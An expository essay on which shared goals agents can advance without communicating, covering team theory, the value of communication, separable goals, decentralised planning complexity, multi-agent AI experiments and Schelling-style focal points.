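# Which Goals Cooperating Agents Can Advance Without Communication

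## What it means to cooperate without communicating

Cooperation without communication is the pursuit of a shared goal by agents that cannot send one another messages. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on information, such as a person, a robot, a firm or a running program. Economists were studying the problem by the early 1960s and called it team theory. Control engineers call it decentralised control, and computer scientists call it multi-agent planning. All of them want to know which goals agents can still reach without messages, and how much worse they do on the rest.

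Consider two robots searching a collapsed tunnel system, where radio range is short and concrete and metal weaken the signal further. Rossano, Lim and How (2026) note in *Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows* that a robot team can hardly stay connected throughout such a search without giving up much of its coverage. So the robots separate and lose contact. Each can still map its own branch of the tunnels, and two maps are worth more than one, though one robot may unknowingly re-explore ground the other has already covered. They can meet at the main shaft at three o'clock if they agreed to beforehand, but otherwise they have to guess. If one robot finds a survivor under a beam that takes two robots to lift, it can't lift the beam, because its partner has no reason to come. The robots have the same hardware and objective in all these cases, but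 the cases differ in how the payoff depends on the robots' combined actions and in what each robot knows when it has to act.

### Goals and information

A goal here is a payoff, meaning a number assigned to each combination of a state of the world and the actions of all the agents. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, write it as a function R(s, a), where s is the state and a lists what every agent does. This definition is broader than the everyday meaning of "goal". It covers both "find the survivor" and "be at the shaft together", and it allows partial credit for partial success.

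A common-interest goal gives every agent the same payoff, so no agent gains by deviating from the best joint plan. Pynadath and Tambe define a team as a group of agents that share such a goal. Other theories of teamwork also require joint commitments or mutual beliefs, which Pynadath and Tambe value only insofar as they raise the payoff. Agents often need to communicate to form these commitments or beliefs, so requiring either would exclude many groups of silent agents by definition.

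In *Team Decision Theory*, Mahajan and Yüksel use "information structure" to mean the specification of what each decision maker knows when it acts. An agent's plan is a rule that gives an action for whatever the agent might have observed, and a joint plan is one such rule per agent. Without communication, robot 1's rule cannot depend on anything that only robot 2 has observed.

*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) illustrates the restriction with two robots on a grid that try to meet as quickly as possible. Each robot observes only its own coordinates, and any move may fail and leave the robot where it was. The robots can agree on a meeting cell in advance, but if robot 1 then fails to move five times in a row, a different cell might be quicker. Robot 2 will still head for the original cell because it cannot observe robot 1's position.

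### One payoff table, several equilibria

Now suppose the tunnels contain two rubble piles, and it takes both robots to clear either one. Clearing the north pile is worth 10 and clearing the south pile is worth 6. A robot alone at either pile achieves nothing. The robots share the payoff, so each cell of the table needs only one number.

| | Robot 2 goes north | Robot 2 goes south |
|---|---|---|
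| **Robot 1 goes north** | 10 | 0 |
| **Robot 1 goes south** | 0 | 6 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Both robots going north is one. Both going south is another, even though it yields a smaller reward, because a robot that leaves the south pile by itself reduces the reward from 6 to 0. In a third equilibrium, each robot picks at random and goes north with probability 3/8. Its partner then has no reason to prefer either direction, because it expects 10 × 3/8 = 3.75 from going north and 6 × 5/8 = 3.75 from going south, which is less than it would get in either of the other equilibria.

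Team theorists call this person-by-person optimality. Mahajan and Yüksel distinguish it from true optimality, where no change to any number of rules at once would do better. They cite a 1962 result by the economist Roy Radner that gives conditions under which the two coincide. If the loss is a smooth, convex function of the actions (bowl-shaped, with no second dip), and no agent's action affects what another observes, then any person-by-person optimum is the true optimum. The rubble table fails the convexity condition because it has two separate peaks, and a pair of robots can end up at the lower one with neither able to improve the result alone.

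A common interest therefore removes any temptation to cheat, but each agent is still uncertain about what the other will do. When the payoffs for matching are 10 and 6, the higher payoff at least gives both robots a reason to choose the north pile. If both payoffs are 10, neither pile is better, and robots that each toss a coin will match half the time, for an average payoff of 5. They can do better if one pile is a focal point, an option that stands out to both.

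### Messages, and what remains without them

A message is a signal that one agent deliberately sends to another through a dedicated channel. Pynadath and Tambe model messages as acts that change what the receivers believe but leave the rest of the world unchanged, though they acknowledge that this distinction is sometimes unclear in practice. They define a team without communication as one whose set of possible messages is empty, and note that ordinary actions in such a team may still carry information. This usage is common in the field, but it can wrongly suggest that agents without messages learn nothing about each other.

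Agents that can't send messages can still learn a good deal through implicit communication, the information that one agent gains from the effects of another's actions on the world. *Analyzing Myopic Approaches for Multi-Agent Communication* (Becker, Carlin and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a robot that tries to move forward and fails. Its wheels may be spinning, or another robot may be in the way, so the failure changes its estimate of where the other robot is, even though nobody meant to tell it anything. Implicit communication can also be deliberate, in which case control theorists call it signalling. For example, a robot might drag a plank across a tunnel entrance to mark that branch as searched. The plank is still not a message in the sense used here, because nobody provided planks as a communication channel.

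Silence is a trickier case because it can convey information. Becker and colleagues describe Alice, who has gone to the shop for ingredients, and Bob, who has started cooking at home. Both have phones. Bob does not need to keep calling, since he knows that Alice would have called if the shop had run out. He could not infer anything about the shop from her silence if she had no way to call him.

Agents can also behave alike with no information passing between them if their choices have a common cause, which is an earlier event or shared condition that influences both, such as the same training, culture or clock. Hans Reichenbach's example is a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through the example with numbers.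 Suppose the food is tainted with probability 0.1, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise. Each is then ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 0.17 × 0.17 = 2.89% of nights. The actual figure is 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 7.3%, about two and a half times as high.

If tainted food makes a play's leading man and leading lady ill, neither illness causes the other. Once we know whether the food was tainted, learning that the leading man is ill does not change the probability that the leading lady is. Reichenbach said that the common cause "screens off" one illness from the other. Choices can be correlated in the same way. Two robots that run the same search program may both turn left at every fork, so seeing one turn left is good evidence that the other does too, but forcing one to turn right would not affect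 the other. Reichenbach's wider principle is that every correlation between events comes either from one causing the other or from a common cause that screens them off. This principle is controversial, and entangled particles in quantum mechanics are the best-known apparent exception. Two agents' choices can be correlated without either affecting the other, whether or not the principle is true.

A prior agreement is a plan, rule or set of roles that the agents fix before they separate. Stone (1998), in *PTS Domains*, describes robot soccer teams that can plan freely before the game and at half-time but have only a weak, unreliable communication channel during play. Their "locker-room agreements" are protocols that every player remembers identically. Such an agreement is a common cause of what the players later do, but one that the agents made deliberately and had to communicate to make. Culture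 is harder to classify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on convention, people choose their conventions "either explicitly or implicitly". Two drivers who both keep to the right have usually never agreed on anything with each other, so for them the convention works as a common cause.

Prior agreements cannot include what agents learn after making them. Rossano and colleagues observe that robots have to choose a rendezvous point with limited knowledge of the terrain, and that reaching it later may require a long detour back through space they have already explored. Stone notes that rigid roles similarly break down when a robot fails or something blocks a route. He proposes agreeing in advance on formations within which players can swap roles as the game changes. This lets a player respond to what it can see for itself, but not to what only a teammate has seen.

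### Three ways for information to pass

Goldman and Zilberstein distinguish three ways in which agents can come to share information while they work.

- **Direct communication** is the sending of messages, as when one robot tells another to bring a tool to a certain spot.
- **Indirect communication** runs through observations. Two robots may have agreed that if robot 1 sees robot 2 at location A they will meet at one place, and otherwise at another. Robot 2's position then does the work of a message.
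- **Common uncontrollable features** are parts of the world that both agents can observe and neither can influence. The example is the weather: the robots meet at one place if the sun shines and at the other if it does not.

Without direct communication, agents can still coordinate through shared observations or indirect communication. Two robots can use sunshine to choose the same meeting place, but neither can use it to tell the other what it has found, because neither can affect the weather. A robot can share its findings through indirect communication if its actions affect what the other observes. Both examples also depend on a prior agreement. Seeing the same sky does not help two robots meet unless they have already agreed where to go when it is sunny.

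Indirect communication can replace messages entirely. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that, for teams whose combined observations reveal the whole state, a problem with direct communication can be rewritten as one with only indirect communication. The construction adds one bit to the state of the world, which marks each round as a round for talking or a round for acting. In a talking round, an agent acts by displaying its latest observation, which the other agent then sees. So whether a team is worse off without a message channel depends on how much of each agent's behaviour the others can see.

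### The value of communication

Any goal can be tested by its value of communication, which is the best expected result with free messages minus the best expected result without them. This value is never negative for a common-interest goal. Pynadath and Tambe prove that when messages are free, a team that reports every observation does at least as well as a team with any other communication policy, because agents with more information can still act as they would have with less. If no agent observes anything, the agents have nothing to tell each other about the state of the world.

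An example from Becker and colleagues shows how to calculate the value of communication. Rover 1 collects a rock sample that is equally likely to be type A or type B, and rover 2 must choose between a site that yields an A and one that yields a B. The team's total is 12 if the samples match and 2 if they don't. Without messages, rover 2 picks a site and sticks to it, and the team averages 7. With free messages, the team always gets 12, so the value of communication is 5. Becker and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for the net gain from sending a message at a given moment. If rover 2 is heading for the A site and rover 1 has just found a B, that gain is 12 − 2 = 10, less the cost of the message. This happens half the time, so with free messages the average gain is also 5.

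Messages are not necessarily valuable just because agents lack information. Mahajan and Yüksel give a small team problem with three possible states. Agent 1 chooses up or down, agent 2 chooses left or right, and they try to keep the loss low.

| State | Probability | Up, left | Up, right | Down, left | Down, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
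| 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Agent 1 cannot tell state 2 from state 3, and agent 2 cannot tell state 1 from state 2. In the best plan, agent 1 goes up in state 1 and down otherwise, while agent 2 goes right unless the state is 3. The losses in the three states are then 0, 1 and 0, an average of 0.3. Each is the lowest possible loss in its state, so two agents who knew the state exactly would do no better. Communication therefore has zero value here, even though each agent lacks some information.

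*Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) defines a measure that explains the contrast, the coordination information gap. An agent's gap is its uncertainty about its own best action given what it observes, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the full state. Rover 2 has a gap of one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. In the three-state problem both gaps are zero, because each agent observes exactly the distinction its choice depends on. How information is distributed across a team therefore matters as much as how much of it is missing. *TeamGym* (2026) tests whether the differences in success rate between communication structures change with how the needed information is distributed across a team of AI agents.

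For many goals, the value of communication also depends on what the agents agreed on beforehand. Suppose both rubble piles in the earlier example are now worth 10. Robots that chose a pile before they separated collect 10 with or without a radio, so communication adds nothing. Robots with no agreement, and nothing else to steer them to the same pile, average 5, so a radio is worth 5 to them. Goldman and Zilberstein assume that agents can share everything at the planning stage, reasoning that limits on communication rarely apply before the work begins. That assumption is reasonable for two rovers with one operator, but much less so for strangers or for programs that different people started at different times.

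Even when agents can agree on anything in advance, losing communication also makes the best joint plan harder to compute. Pynadath and Tambe show that computing it without communication is NEXP-complete when the team's combined observations leave part of the state hidden, so provably no algorithm can solve the problem in time polynomial in its size. With free communication, the problem is PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning for one agent with a partial view, because a team that shares every observation can plan as a single agent.

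## Goals that divide into separate parts, and the cost when they do not

Agents lose nothing by being unable to communicate when their goal is separable, meaning that its total value is a sum of parts that each depend on only one agent's actions and information. Each agent can then plan without the heavy computation just described. For two agents, the payoff is u₁(x₁, a₁) + u₂(x₂, a₂), where xᵢ is what agent i observes and aᵢ is what it does.

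Suppose each robot in the tunnels has reached a fork in its own branch and has only enough battery to map one side. Robot 1 can map a gallery worth 8 or one worth 5, and robot 2 can map a gallery worth 7 or one worth 3. Choosing the better gallery adds 3 to the team's total for robot 1 and 4 for robot 2, whatever the other robot does. If both choose their better gallery, the team gets 15, the highest possible total.

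In general, under any joint plan, even one in which both agents know everything, agent 1's part cannot exceed the largest value of u₁ that its observation allows, and the same is true of agent 2's part and u₂. The total therefore cannot exceed the sum of these two maximum values. Agents that maximise their own parts reach that sum using only their own observations, so the value of communication is zero. They don't need to agree beforehand on what to do either, because if two galleries are worth the same, it makes no difference which one a robot picks.

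The agents' information has to divide too, not just their actions. Suppose one of robot 1's galleries may be flooded, and robot 2 has heard water through the wall. The total is still the value of robot 1's map plus the value of robot 2's, but robot 1's best choice now depends on something only robot 2 knows, so a message would help.

Agents can also maximise some totals that are not sums by each maximising its own part. For example, two robots might take different routes in search of one survivor who could be found from either route. If their chances of noticing the survivor are 0.6 and 0.5, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. This total rises whenever either robot improves its own chance, so each can work on its own part and ignore the other.

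### Two pumps and one generator

Most goals have some interaction between the agents, and team theory has a standard model for measuring what that interaction costs. *Communication and Influence* credits it to the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, who published it in 1972. In the model, two agents share the payoff

2a₁x₁ + 2a₂x₂ − a₁² − a₂² − 2q·a₁a₂

In this example, two robots pump water out of two flooded branches, both drawing power from one generator. The number xᵢ is how much more urgent than usual the pumping is in robot i's branch, and aᵢ is how far above its usual setting the robot runs its pump. Either can be negative. The payoff is the team's gain over leaving both pumps at their usual settings. The squared terms are the penalty for moving a pump away from its usual setting. The last term is the interaction, with q between −1 and 1. If q is zero, the goal is separable.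 If q is positive, giving one pump extra power makes extra power for the other less beneficial to the team.

Robot i sees only xᵢ. The two readings have a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions) with correlation r, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. One reading gives no information about the other when r = 0, and the two are always equal when r = 1.

To find the best plan without messages, suppose robot 2 follows the rule a₂ = b·x₂ for some number b. Robot 1 sees x₁, expects x₂ to be r·x₁ on average, and so expects robot 2's setting to be b·r·x₁. Its best response is the a₁ that maximises

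2a₁x₁ − a₁² − 2q·a₁·b·r·x₁

Setting the derivative to zero gives a₁ = (1 − qrb)x₁. The robots are in symmetric positions, so we can look for a rule that is the best response to itself. That requires b = 1 − qrb, so b = 1/(1 + qr).

This shows only that neither robot gains by changing its rule alone. Radner's 1962 theorem, mentioned earlier, implies that they cannot gain by changing both rules together either, because the payoff has a single peak when q is between −1 and 1 and neither robot's action affects what the other observes. *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems* (Ho and Chu, 1972) proves the theorem for teams of this kind. It first shows that the expected loss is strictly convex in the agents' rules, so there can be only one optimum. It then shows that the coefficients of a linear rule can always be chosen to satisfy the conditions for an optimum.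 *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures* (Ui, 2008) gives a general formula for the coefficients, which reduces to 1/(1 + qr) here.

The value of the plan follows by averaging. Under the rule aᵢ = b·xᵢ, the average of aᵢxᵢ is b, the average of aᵢ² is b², and the average of a₁a₂ is b²r. The expected payoff is 4b − 2b²(1 + qr), and substituting b = 1/(1 + qr) turns this into

2/(1 + qr)

With free messages both robots know both readings. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives a₁ + q·a₂ = x₁ and q·a₁ + a₂ = x₂, so robot 1 sets a₁ = (x₁ − q·x₂)/(1 − q²), and robot 2 does the same with the readings swapped. At these settings the payoff equals a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, and its average is

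2(1 − qr)/(1 − q²)

When the readings are uncorrelated (r = 0), the team without messages earns 2 at every value of q. The team with messages earns 2 when q = 0, about 2.67 when q = 0.5 and about 10.53 when q = 0.9. The team without messages therefore earns 100%, 75% and 19% as much as the team with messages at these three values of q.

In this case, stronger interaction raises what the robots could earn if they talked and leaves the silent team no worse off. The cost terms can be rewritten as q(a₁ + a₂)² + (1 − q)(a₁² + a₂²), so at q = 0.9 they depend almost entirely on the combined load on the generator. Robots that know both readings can move a lot of power from one pump to the other while barely changing that load. Such transfers account for about 10 of the 10.53. A silent robot can't safely make its half of a transfer because it doesn't know whether its partner is cutting back.

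The percentages also depend on what counts as zero, which here is leaving both pumps at their usual settings. If those settings already earned the team 100, the comparison at q = 0.9 would be 102 against 110.5, and the silent team would keep 92% of the total. The value of communication, which is the difference between the two totals, is about 8.5 on either scale.

### When one agent's information hints at the other's

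Correlated readings narrow the gap, because each robot can partly infer what its partner has seen. Dividing the silent team's value by the value with messages gives the share that survives:

(1 − q²)/(1 − q²r²)

| | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **q = 0** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **q = 0.5** | 75% | 80% | 94% | 100% |
| **q = 0.9** | 19% | 24% | 55% | 100% |

A moderate correlation helps little. At q = 0.9, raising r from 0 to 0.5 lifts the share by five points. Negative correlations give the same shares as positive ones, because a reading that is reliably opposite to the partner's is as informative as one that reliably matches it.

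The robots benefit from the correlation only if their rules take account of it. Suppose q = 0.9 and r = 0.9, and each robot ignores the other and sets aᵢ = xᵢ, as it would if the goal were separable. Both pumps then tend to speed up together, and the team averages 2 − 2qr = 0.38. With the best silent rule, each robot holds back, setting aᵢ = 0.55xᵢ, and the team averages 1.10. With messages, it averages 2.00. The best silent rule therefore closes nearly half the gap between ignoring the partner and exchanging messages. The robots might not need to agree on these rules in advance, because there is only one best pair and each robot could calculate it if it knew q and r and could rely on its partner to do the same calculation.

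Whether agents that can't talk should share a source of information depends on how their actions interact. Suppose both pumps should respond to one hidden quantity, such as the rate at which water is entering the tunnels, and the only gauges are inaccurate. The robots could read the same gauge and make the same error, or they could each read a different one. Ui recounts a 1990 result by the economist Jacques Crémer that a shared source is better when the agents' actions reinforce each other, and separate sources are better when the actions get in each other's way. For example, two robots that overload the generator together do worse if they also make the same error about the water. If the hidden quantity and the gauge error both have variance 1, Ui's formulas give the team 1/(1 + q) with one gauge and 2/(2 + q) with two. When the actions interfere, at q = 0.5, the team gets 0.67 with one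 gauge and 0.80 with two. When they reinforce each other, at q = −0.5, it gets 2.00 with one gauge and 1.33 with two.

A small amount of communication can sometimes recover most of the value. *Allocation of Resources in a Team* (Groves and Radner, 1972) studies a team of enterprise managers, who each know their own production conditions, and a resource manager, who knows how much of a scarce input is available. The resource manager announces a price, and each enterprise replies with the quantity it would want at that price. With this single exchange, the team does exactly as well as it would if the enterprises sent the resource manager everything they knew. It does worse than it would with complete communication among everyone, but the shortfall stays below a fixed bound while the gain over no communication grows at least in proportion to the number of enterprises, so the percentage loss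 is negligible in a large team. The result relies on quadratic production functions and on random conditions that are independent across enterprises, but it suggests that agents coupled only through a shared resource, like the two pumps, may need little communication.

These neat formulas are not typical of team problems. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* contrasts Radner's linear solution with Tsitsiklis and Athans's proof that team problems are NP-hard in general, even when each agent acts only once. No known algorithm solves NP-hard problems in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

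### Separate problems over time

Unlike the pumps, which act once, a robot exploring a tunnel acts hundreds of times, and each move affects what it can do and see next. Researchers model this with a decentralised Markov decision process, in which several agents act in steps. The next state depends only on the current state and the agents' actions, and the agents' observations together reveal the whole state. If the observations leave part of the state hidden, the process is called "partially observable". Goldman and Zilberstein identify conditions under which a decentralised Markov decision process splits into separate problems, one for each agent.

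**Transitions are independent** when the state divides into one part per agent and each agent's next local state depends only on its own current local state and action. In symbols, Pr(s₁′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂, s₂′) = Pr(s₁′ | s₁, a₁), and the same holds for agent 2. Two rovers driving on open ground satisfy this condition. It fails if there is an obstacle they can move, because when both push it from different sides, each rover's next position depends on the other's action.

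Agents have **independent observations** when what each one observes depends only on its own local state and action. A rover that reads its own coordinates satisfies this condition. Goldman and Zilberstein give an example that breaks it, in which the rovers carry flashlights and what one can see depends on where the other is and whether its light is on. A rover planning only for itself would have no reason to use its light to help the other see.

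Rewards are **additive** when the team's reward is the sum of local rewards, one per agent. Mapping separate branches satisfies this condition, at least roughly. Two rovers trying to meet do not satisfy it, even if they move and observe independently, because the value of one rover's position depends on where the other is.

When all three conditions hold, the problem is equivalent to n ordinary single-agent problems, so each agent can solve its own and the combined solutions are optimal for the team. This applies the earlier argument about separable goals to whole sequences of actions. Without the independence conditions, an additive reward doesn't guarantee a separable goal over time, because one rover's push or flashlight can change what the other can earn later.

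The difficulty of planning falls sharply as the conditions come in.

| What holds | Difficulty of finding the best joint plan |
|---|---|
| Combined observations reveal the state, nothing more | NEXP-complete |
| Also independent transitions and observations | NP-complete |
| Also a single goal state and equal costs for all actions | P-complete |
| Independent transitions and observations, with additive rewards | n separate single-agent problems |

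The first drop in difficulty comes from what an agent has to remember. In the general problem, an agent's old observations may hold clues about what its partner has done, so its plan must give an action for every possible sequence of observations. With two possible observations per step, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences after ten steps. If the agent also has two actions, Goldman and Zilberstein's formula gives about 2¹⁰²⁴ possible plans, a number with 309 digits. They prove that when transitions and observations are independent, an agent needs to know only its current local state and the time. With two local states, two actions and ten steps, there are then 2²⁰ plans, about a million.

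A million plans is manageable, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of local states and steps, and the best plan for one agent still depends on the other's. Additive rewards remove that dependence. Each agent can then use dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step to find the best action in each local state at each step, which takes polynomial time.

In the row with a single goal state, planning can divide even though the reward does not. Suppose the rovers must meet, and the only possible place is their lander. Neither rover can earn the reward alone, but each does best by taking the quickest route to the lander, which it can work out for itself. With several possible meeting places, each rover can compute its best route to each one, and the team adopts the pair of routes with the highest value. Goldman and Zilberstein show that this method is optimal as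 long as neither rover ever reaches a point where it would do better to switch to another meeting place, as can happen after bad luck on the way.

Some problems in which agents affect one another also reduce to simpler ones. Ho and Chu study teams whose members act in order. They call the information "partially nested" if any member whose observations depend on an earlier member's action also knows everything that earlier member knew. The later member can then use the agreed rules to work out exactly what the earlier one did and subtract its effect. The remaining problem is like that of the pumps, and with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normal noise the best rules are again linear. Without nesting, the best rules may not be linear. The best-known example is Witsenhausen's 1968 counterexample, which Başar places within a wider class of such problems.

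Adding messages can make the best plan harder to find. *Joint Communication-Control Strategy Optimization with Partially Nested Information Structures* (You and Zhang, 2026) considers an agent that tells others what it did but not what it knew at the time. The others' information then depends on the action but doesn't include the information behind it, so the information structure is no longer nested. The paper constructs examples in which the optimal rules become nonlinear or no optimal plan exists. A free message can't reduce what the team could achieve in principle, but it can remove the structure that made the problem tractable.

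Real teams are often in contact only some of the time. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) models agents that move in and out of contact at random times, with probabilities that may depend on where they are and what they do. Full contact and permanent silence are special cases of the model. Aircraft and boats evacuating patients under radio jamming, for instance, have to weigh a route's value against its chance of restoring contact. Agents with a separable goal can ignore that chance, because renewed contact would not change what any of them should do.

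### Searching for software flaws

Finding security flaws in software is close to a separable goal. An agent that overlooks a flaw in one file does not harm another agent's work on a different file. The total is the number of distinct flaws the agents find, which is less than the sum of their individual counts only when agents find the same flaw. That duplicated effort is a problem that belongs with goals that need different roles.

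Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) compares two ways of running such a search. In one, independent agents each examined an assigned section of code. In the other, 45 agents received the same prompt to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all 45 shared a forum where they could coordinate. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent ruled on whether each flaw was real and new.

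With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The coordinating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Communication therefore appears to have tripled the number of flaws found per million tokens, from about 3.2 to 9.9.

Most of that apparent return could have other causes. Anthropic told the independent agents to look only in each project's core directories, and about half of the flaws the other group found were elsewhere. Within the core directories, Anthropic judges that the two methods used a comparable number of tokens per flaw. The coordinating agents also had four times the budget, and they could search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find, build tools and specialise. Any of these could have helped without a forum. Isolating the effect of messages would require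 running the same 45 agents with the same scope and budget but without the forum.

The comparison within the core directories fits a nearly separable goal. So does the roughly constant rate at which the coordinating agents kept finding flaws, with no sign that they were running out of separate places to look. The two methods had only 12 finds in common, and the small independent search found 9 flaws that the much larger coordinated search missed. Anthropic expects specialisation and coordination to outperform independent search in future, and they may well do so, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

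### When the decisive facts are spread across a group

Anthropic also tested a goal at the opposite extreme, where no agent's information is enough by itself. Psychologists call this kind of task a "hidden profile". Suppose four people are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same three points in favour of candidate A, and each knows a different point in favour of candidate B. Each person counts three points for A and one for B, and votes for A. Together they have three points for A and four for B. If they vote without talking, they unanimously choose the wrong candidate, although each has drawn a sensible conclusion from the facts they had.

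In Anthropic's version, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, in settings such as hiring, investment and buying property, and then voted. Each model played 400 episodes. Groups of Mythos 5, the most capable model in the test, chose the right option by majority about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

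The agents in this test could talk, so the scores measure how well they used messages, not how well a silent group would have done. The single agent's near-perfect score shows that the facts were sufficient and that the models could reason from them. The value of communication, which assumes the best possible use of messages, is therefore high for this goal, and most of the groups captured little of it. We can't tell exactly why from the scores. Unlike the single agent, an agent in a group has to recognise that its own fact matters and mention it, and the others have to give it enough weight to abandon an apparent consensus. Anthropic points out that human groups fail at such tasks in similar ways, either because nobody volunteers the unshared facts or because nobody presses them once a consensus has formed.

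A working communication channel does not guarantee good results, so comparing agents with and without one may understate how much messages could help.

### Someone had to divide the work

One objection is that separable goals look easy only because someone coordinated the agents beforehand, so the agents did communicate, but through a third party. For example, Anthropic's researchers told each independent agent which code to examine, and an operator sent one robot into the left tunnel and the other into the right.

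The objection is correct, though limited. A goal is separable relative to a division of the work, and the claim that communication adds nothing applies once that division is in place. Identical agents with no assignments and no way to tell themselves apart may all start with the same file.

Dividing the work still takes much less communication than staying in contact. Telling an agent which of 45 sections to examine takes less than six bits of information, and it can happen before anyone has discovered anything. After that, the agent can act on thousands of observations without reporting any of them. Sometimes nobody has to assign anything, as when a tunnel collapses between two robots that are already in different branches.

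A more serious worry is that the division may be a bad one, since it can reflect only what the planner knew beforehand. The independent agents in the flaw search never looked outside the core directories, where the other group made about half of its finds. The assignment was at fault, because a broader one would have let them look there without any messages. A division can also leave in place interactions that the planner overlooked. Pumping robots that each have their own branch still share a generator. With q and r both at 0.9, robots that treat their branches as separate problems earn 0.38, when they could have earned 1.10 without communicating.

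Agents can also divide the work themselves. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, using a forum and a shared code repository. Agents running two older models often wrote conflicting changes, many of which never made it into the game. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview largely avoided conflicts, but mostly by keeping to their own files, which turned the joint project into something close to a set of separate ones. It is hard to tell whether this made the games worse, because they were poor under every arrangement. Anthropic attributes the poor quality to the models' lack of taste.

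## Goals that need everyone to make the same choice

Some goals require every agent to do the same thing, so dividing up the work doesn't help. Two robots that have lost contact in the tunnels and want to regroup have to go to the same shaft, but it doesn't matter which one. Game theorists call this a pure matching game. Each agent chooses from the same m options without seeing what the others choose. If they all choose the same option, they share a payoff v, whichever option it is. Otherwise they get nothing.

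### Why the payoffs cannot settle it

Suppose there are ten shafts. Both robots going to any one shaft is a Nash equilibrium, as with the two equally valuable rubble piles. Swapping the names of two shafts would leave the payoff table unchanged, so robots that reason only from the payoffs have no basis for favouring one shaft and can only choose at random. Two robots that do this meet one time in ten, and three robots all meet one time in a hundred. In general, n agents choosing at random among m options all match with probability 1/mⁿ⁻¹.

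With ten shafts, free messages therefore raise two robots' expected payoff by 90% of v if the robots have no other way to coordinate. To do better without messages, they need information that the payoff table leaves out, such as the shafts' names, positions or appearance, which game theorists call labels. Labels help only if both agents see them the same way. For example, the rule "take the first shaft on the list" works only if both robots' lists start with the same shaft.

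### Schelling's meeting place

The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people are good at using labels to make the same choice. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had no plan and no way to contact each other. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Meeting there is no better than meeting in a library, but the terminal is a traditional meeting place. In another question, two people each claim part of $100 in writing, and neither gets anything if the claims total more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed exactly $50.

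Schelling argues that each person knows the other is also trying to match, so both can look for a clue that the other will notice and expect them to notice. The clue picks out a focal point for each person's expectation of "what the other expects him to be expected to do". The clue doesn't have to be a good reason for any other choice, and which clue works depends on who is looking. Schelling's respondents, for example, were in New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to New York arrive at Grand Central.

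This leaves open how people get from the clue to a choice. There are three main explanations, and they make different predictions.

### Habit, guesswork and team reasoning

The simplest explanation is shared habit. On this account, people lean towards certain options for reasons unrelated to matching, and a common cause, such as growing up in the same culture, makes them lean the same way. They can then match without thinking about each other. If 60% of people would go to Grand Central anyway, two people picked at random will both go there 36% of the time.

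Level-k theory adds a belief about the partner. A level-0 player picks whatever appeals to them. A level-1 player assumes the partner is level-0 and makes the best response, which in a matching game is the option level-0 players pick most often. A level-2 player assumes the partner is level-1, and so on. In the closely related cognitive hierarchy theory, players expect a mixture of all the lower levels. When all options have the same payoff, the best response to any choice is to copy it, so every higher level makes the same choice as level 1.

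This kind of guessing can turn a slight preference for one option into full agreement. If level-0 players split 40–35–25 over three options, two of them match 34.5% of the time, while two higher-level players who know the split always match. But the theory doesn't help if the level-0 picks are evenly spread, and it predicts that players will fail to match if they disagree about which pick is the most popular.

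A player using team reasoning asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what my partner will probably do?" Each player looks for the rule that would give the best result if everyone followed it, then follows it and trusts the others to have found the same one. For example, two robots may need to meet at one of four shafts that they can tell apart only by whether there is a ladder, which three of them have. If both follow the rule "go to a shaft with a ladder", they meet one time in three, whereas the rule "go to the shaft without a ladder" always brings them together. A team reasoner chooses the second rule, even if most robots would prefer a ladder and would expect their partners to prefer one too.

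*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) states this idea in terms of symmetry. It sorts the options into classes whose members stand out equally. If only one class has a single member, that member can serve as the focal point. If several classes have a single member, the players also have to agree on which of those classes stands out most. This is a difficulty for team reasoning, because choosing a rule for making that choice is itself a matching game. For example, someone asked to match on a number from 1 to 100 can make a case for 1 as the smallest, 100 as the largest or 50 as the middle.

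### Telling the explanations apart

*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) compared people who could give any answer they liked with people who were trying to match a partner's answer. The most common colour was blue in the first group (39%) and red in the second (59%). The most common number was 7 in the first group (11%) and 1 in the second (40%). When choosing between heads and tails, 76% of the first group and 87% of the second chose heads.

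Shared habit can't explain why the favourite colour and number changed. Level-1 reasoning doesn't easily explain the change either, because the best response to people who mostly pick blue is blue. It could still be the explanation if players wrongly believed that most people pick red. Testing this requires asking people what they think others pick.

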